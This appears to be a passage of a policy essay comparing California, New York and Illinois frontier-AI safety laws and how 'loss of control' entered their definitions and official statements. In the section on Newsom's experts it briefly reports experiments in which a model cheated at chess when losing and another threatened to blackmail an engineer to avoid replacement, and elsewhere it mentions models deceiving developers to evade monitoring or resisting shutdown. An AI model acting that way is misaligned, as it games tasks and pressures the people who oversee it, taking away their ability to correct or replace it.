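|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047**, California, vetoed 2024 | "Mass casualties", with no number | $500 million, for infrastructure attacks and autonomous crime | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; autonomous crime; other grave harms | Not in the definition; some autonomous behaviour and escapes were reportable |
| **SB 53**, California, signed 2025 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property, for any listed cause | Expert-level help with CBRN weapons; unsupervised cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft; evading control | In the definition, the findings and the reportable incidents |
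| **RAISE Act**, New York, as amended 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | In the definition and the reportable incidents |
| **SB 315**, Illinois, signed 2026 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | Same as SB 53 | In the definition and the reportable incidents |

The new definition settles some questions that SB 1047 left open. It specifies a number of casualties, which an earlier draft of SB 53 put at more than 100, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It also narrows the exclusion for public information. Under SB 1047, a developer might have argued that anything people could get from smaller AI models was already accessible. SB 53 excludes only information available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model", so a weaker chatbot's answers don't count.

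In 2024 Wiener warned repeatedly about criminals using AI to shut down the power grid. SB 1047 would have covered such an attack if the model gave precise instructions for it, but SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". On a plain reading, if a gang had a model write the code for an attack on the grid, checked every step and did $2 billion in damage, none of the three laws would treat that as a catastrophic risk.

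The later laws put more emphasis on what models might do by themselves. President Biden's executive order named evading human control as a danger, but SB 1047's drafters replaced it with costly crimes committed by a model acting autonomously. SB 53 lists both dangers. Only its weapons clause requires a malicious user.

Under SB 53, the risk from a model that evades control counts as catastrophic only if a single incident could endanger more than 50 people or $1 billion in property. Human extinction would qualify if one incident caused it, but a gradual loss of human influence would not, and the law has no catch-all clause that a court might interpret broadly enough to cover it.

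### Stronger words and weaker duties

SB 53 names loss of control but is no stricter about it than SB 1047 was. SB 1047 would have made a developer report a model's escape if it demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 makes a developer report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Under a separate rule, the developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt, but only if the deception happened outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increased catastrophic risk. A developer would therefore not have to report a model that escaped through a careless gap in security, deceived nobody and did no harm.

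Wiener narrowed the reporting rules in this way to satisfy opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September. However, SB 53 makes large developers send the state regular summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Developers must also explain in their published safety plans how they manage the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". These rules are useful against loss of control, but the summaries are confidential, and the state can't order a company to stop using a model because of what a summary contains.

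New York made a similar trade. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 still used SB 1047's term, "critical harm." The *Guide to the RAISE Act* explains that the term meant at least 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, caused by weapons or by crimes that models commit. According to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) describes how the amendments replaced much of the text with California's.

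The amendments therefore lowered New York's casualty threshold and added evading control to the definition. They also removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Hochul evidently bargained over companies' obligations and penalties. She accepted a definition that referred more explicitly to losing control of AI than the one the legislature had sent her.

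A finding in SB 53 warns of catastrophic risks "including artificial intelligence-enabled hacking, biological attacks, and loss of control". New York's law has nearly the same sentence, but it ends at "catastrophic risks". The omission has little legal effect, because the law's definition still covers evading control.

### Newsom's experts

By the time SB 53 reached Newsom, the phrase "loss of control" had a respectable source in the working group on the most advanced AI models that he had set up after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace led the group. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, so it was hard to dismiss the group as a front for people who predict that AI will wipe out humanity.

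In its final report, published in June 2025, the group cited growing evidence of severe risks such as "AI-enabled hacking or biological attacks, and loss of control". Wiener's office quoted those words to explain why California needed SB 53, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. The finding in the law follows them closely. The group also warned that sufficiently capable systems might learn to deceive people and get round their safety mechanisms, and the rule on internal use echoes that warning.

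In its analysis, the Assembly committee went further than the law, as it had in 2024. It gave loss of control its own section, alongside sections on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons. It described a model that cheated at chess when it was losing, and another that threatened to blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It again quoted the 2023 statement on extinction. But it called widespread harm from malicious users or loss of human control "less-established" than deepfakes or bias, and said experts disagreed considerably about AI systems that deceive people or escape control.

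Legislators could read about far more experiments in 2025 than in 2024. This new evidence and the working group's endorsement probably did more to make the phrase acceptable than any change in how Wiener campaigned.

### Why did Newsom sign SB 53?

Newsom signed SB 53 even though its reference to loss of control came closer than SB 1047's wording to the fears that Wiener had avoided mentioning. This suggests that such a reference wasn't enough to make him veto a bill. It doesn't show that the new wording helped SB 53, because Wiener had changed almost everything else too.

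SB 53 has neither SB 1047's ban on dangerous models nor its shutdown requirement. A large developer must publish a safety plan and follow it, but the law sets no standard for how safe the plan has to be. A company that wrote a weak plan and followed it would mostly comply. SB 53 also lacks the duty of reasonable care that SB 1047 would have let the state enforce, and it provides no special damages for a catastrophe, though victims can still sue under ordinary law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the law as Wiener's attempt to step back from direct mandates on how companies operate.

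SB 53 also has smaller fines, capped at $1 million per violation, while SB 1047's would have risen with the cost of training. But unlike most of SB 1047's fines, they can apply before any harm has occurred, for example when a company ignores its own safety plan. Anthropic had proposed something close to this in July 2024.

Wiener made more concessions during 2025. He dropped his proposal for independent audits from 2030, raised the annual revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and removed contractors from the whistleblower rules. The committee, which had called SB 1047 a strong framework for oversight, described SB 53 as "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Wiener had also called SB 1047 "very light-touch" throughout 2024, but this did little to persuade its critics.

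Anthropic also said it supported SB 53 because of the duties it imposed. In its letter to the committee, it praised the bill for relying on disclosure instead of "the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It described catastrophic risk in terms of mass casualties and large financial losses, as people had in 2024, and did not object to the clause on evading control.

The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology industry groups still wanted amendments, but they no longer seemed to doubt the danger. They complained that the bill concentrated on companies with large revenues and so failed to address "the very real risks posed by small but malicious models". This may have been a tactic, since businesses that oppose a law can find it useful to say that it covers too little, as Newsom had in his veto message. Even so, their argument treated the risks as real.

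Newsom also had a stake in the new bill. The Center for AI Safety's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature* calls SB 53 "an attempt to codify" the recommendations of his own working group. If he had vetoed it, he would have had to explain why he was rejecting advice he had asked for.

The Center's Action Fund, the SB 1047 sponsor with the clearest public record on extinction, did not sponsor SB 53. Secure AI Project replaced it as a sponsor alongside Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Opponents could still have complained about doomers, because Nathan Calvin had moved from the Action Fund to Encode and the bill's registered supporters included the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and the Existential Risk Observatory.

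Illinois kept the definition and made the duties stricter. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent safety audits of the most advanced models, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' definitions "virtually identical", so the wording can't explain why Illinois required audits and California didn't. Pritzker had two existing laws to build on, and few of the big AI companies are based in his state.

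The Illinois sponsors also spoke more freely than Wiener had. Daniel Didech, the bill's sponsor in the state House, said the harms were not theoretical, according to the Daily Herald. At the signing, the Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, adapted the proverb about teaching a man to fish. If you teach AI to fish, she said, "it might just empty the whole river trying to figure out how" (Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Her joke describes a system that does enormous damage while pursuing the goal it was given, which is much closer to the usual argument about loss of control than anything in Wiener's 2024 letters.

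### Wiener in 2025 and 2026

Wiener's own language changed less than his bill's. In an interview with TechCrunch shortly before Newsom signed SB 53, he said that the bill was never meant to deal with every risk from AI, and that other bills covered job losses, deepfakes and scams. SB 53 was about catastrophic risk, an issue he said start-up founders and engineers in San Francisco had brought to him. When he explained the danger, he talked, as he had in 2024, about making it harder for people who want to use AI to do serious harm.

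Wiener's statement in the Assembly committee's analysis was even vaguer. He referred to "catastrophic risk" without naming a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control, and promised that the bill would show "that safety does not stifle success". The clearest change is therefore that his office quoted the working group. He was now willing to let the state's experts mention loss of control on his behalf, though he still preferred to talk about criminals when he spoke for himself.

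In October 2025, Scott Wiener announced a run for the San Francisco seat in Congress that Nancy Pelosi had held since 1987. In November 2026 he defeated Connie Chan, a city supervisor whom Pelosi had endorsed, for the seat (CBS News, *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*, 2026). Chan conceded, and Pelosi leaves office in January (Torrez and Seldon, *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*, 2026).

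The result probably wasn't a verdict on SB 1047, even though Pelosi had been one of the bill's most prominent opponents. San Franciscans had known Wiener for years as a campaigner for housing, and they were choosing someone to represent them on every subject before Congress. But the result does show that leading two fights over AI safety didn't end his career in the city with the most to lose if AI companies were driven away.

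### Human control in official statements

By then some national leaders were talking about loss of control much more openly than Wiener. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself "without human direction" (Self, 2026, *Burnham: AI is nearing a 'dangerous tipping point'*). He wanted governments to agree that people should never give up control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called this a "core principle".

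Burnham was answering Liam Byrne, a Labour MP, who published the exchange as *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). Byrne began his question with cybercriminals and hostile states, Wiener's usual subjects. He then said that the "urgent debate" is about companies using AI to improve AI with no humans involved, and that this creates "a new risk of loss of control". Burnham replied by reading from a letter that the government's AI Security Institute had sent him the day before. The institute wrote that AI was already helping companies build their next models, and that it was highly uncertain whether AI could eventually do this without people.

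In 2024 Wiener dismissed loss of control by referring to the *Terminator* films. Two years later Burnham, a prime minister, treated it as an ordinary matter of government and cited his own officials. But neither the tipping point nor the principle of human control refers to extinction, so Burnham's warning covers only part of what Nate Soares had wanted the public debate to include.

The American and Chinese governments had agreed on a much narrower principle in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi said that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That principle concerned what governments would let AI do, and both governments could accept it without believing that a system might resist its operators.

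The European Union went further in its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 to help companies comply with its AI Act. The code names four risks that developers of the most powerful models must examine: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers must consider all four regardless of whether 50 people might be hurt. The code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign it must show some other way that they comply with the act.

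Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act on 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53. It would require developers to test their most advanced systems in a federal programme before release. The harms it lists include a "loss-of-control scenario", use of AI as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and serious damage to civil liberties, competition and the labour market. It defines loss of control broadly enough to include a system that pursues goals its designers did not intend or undermines attempts to shut it down. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of damage in dollars for any of these harms.

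State laws therefore mention loss of control alongside the thresholds, while the European code and Hawley and Blumenthal's bill mention it without them. This is partly because the texts have different purposes. A testing programme can look for signs that a model resists shutdown before anyone knows how much damage it might do. The states' definition also determines when a company has broken the law, and casualties and losses are easier to prove in court than a model's intentions. Burnham's principle sets no threshold either, but it doesn't yet impose duties on any company.
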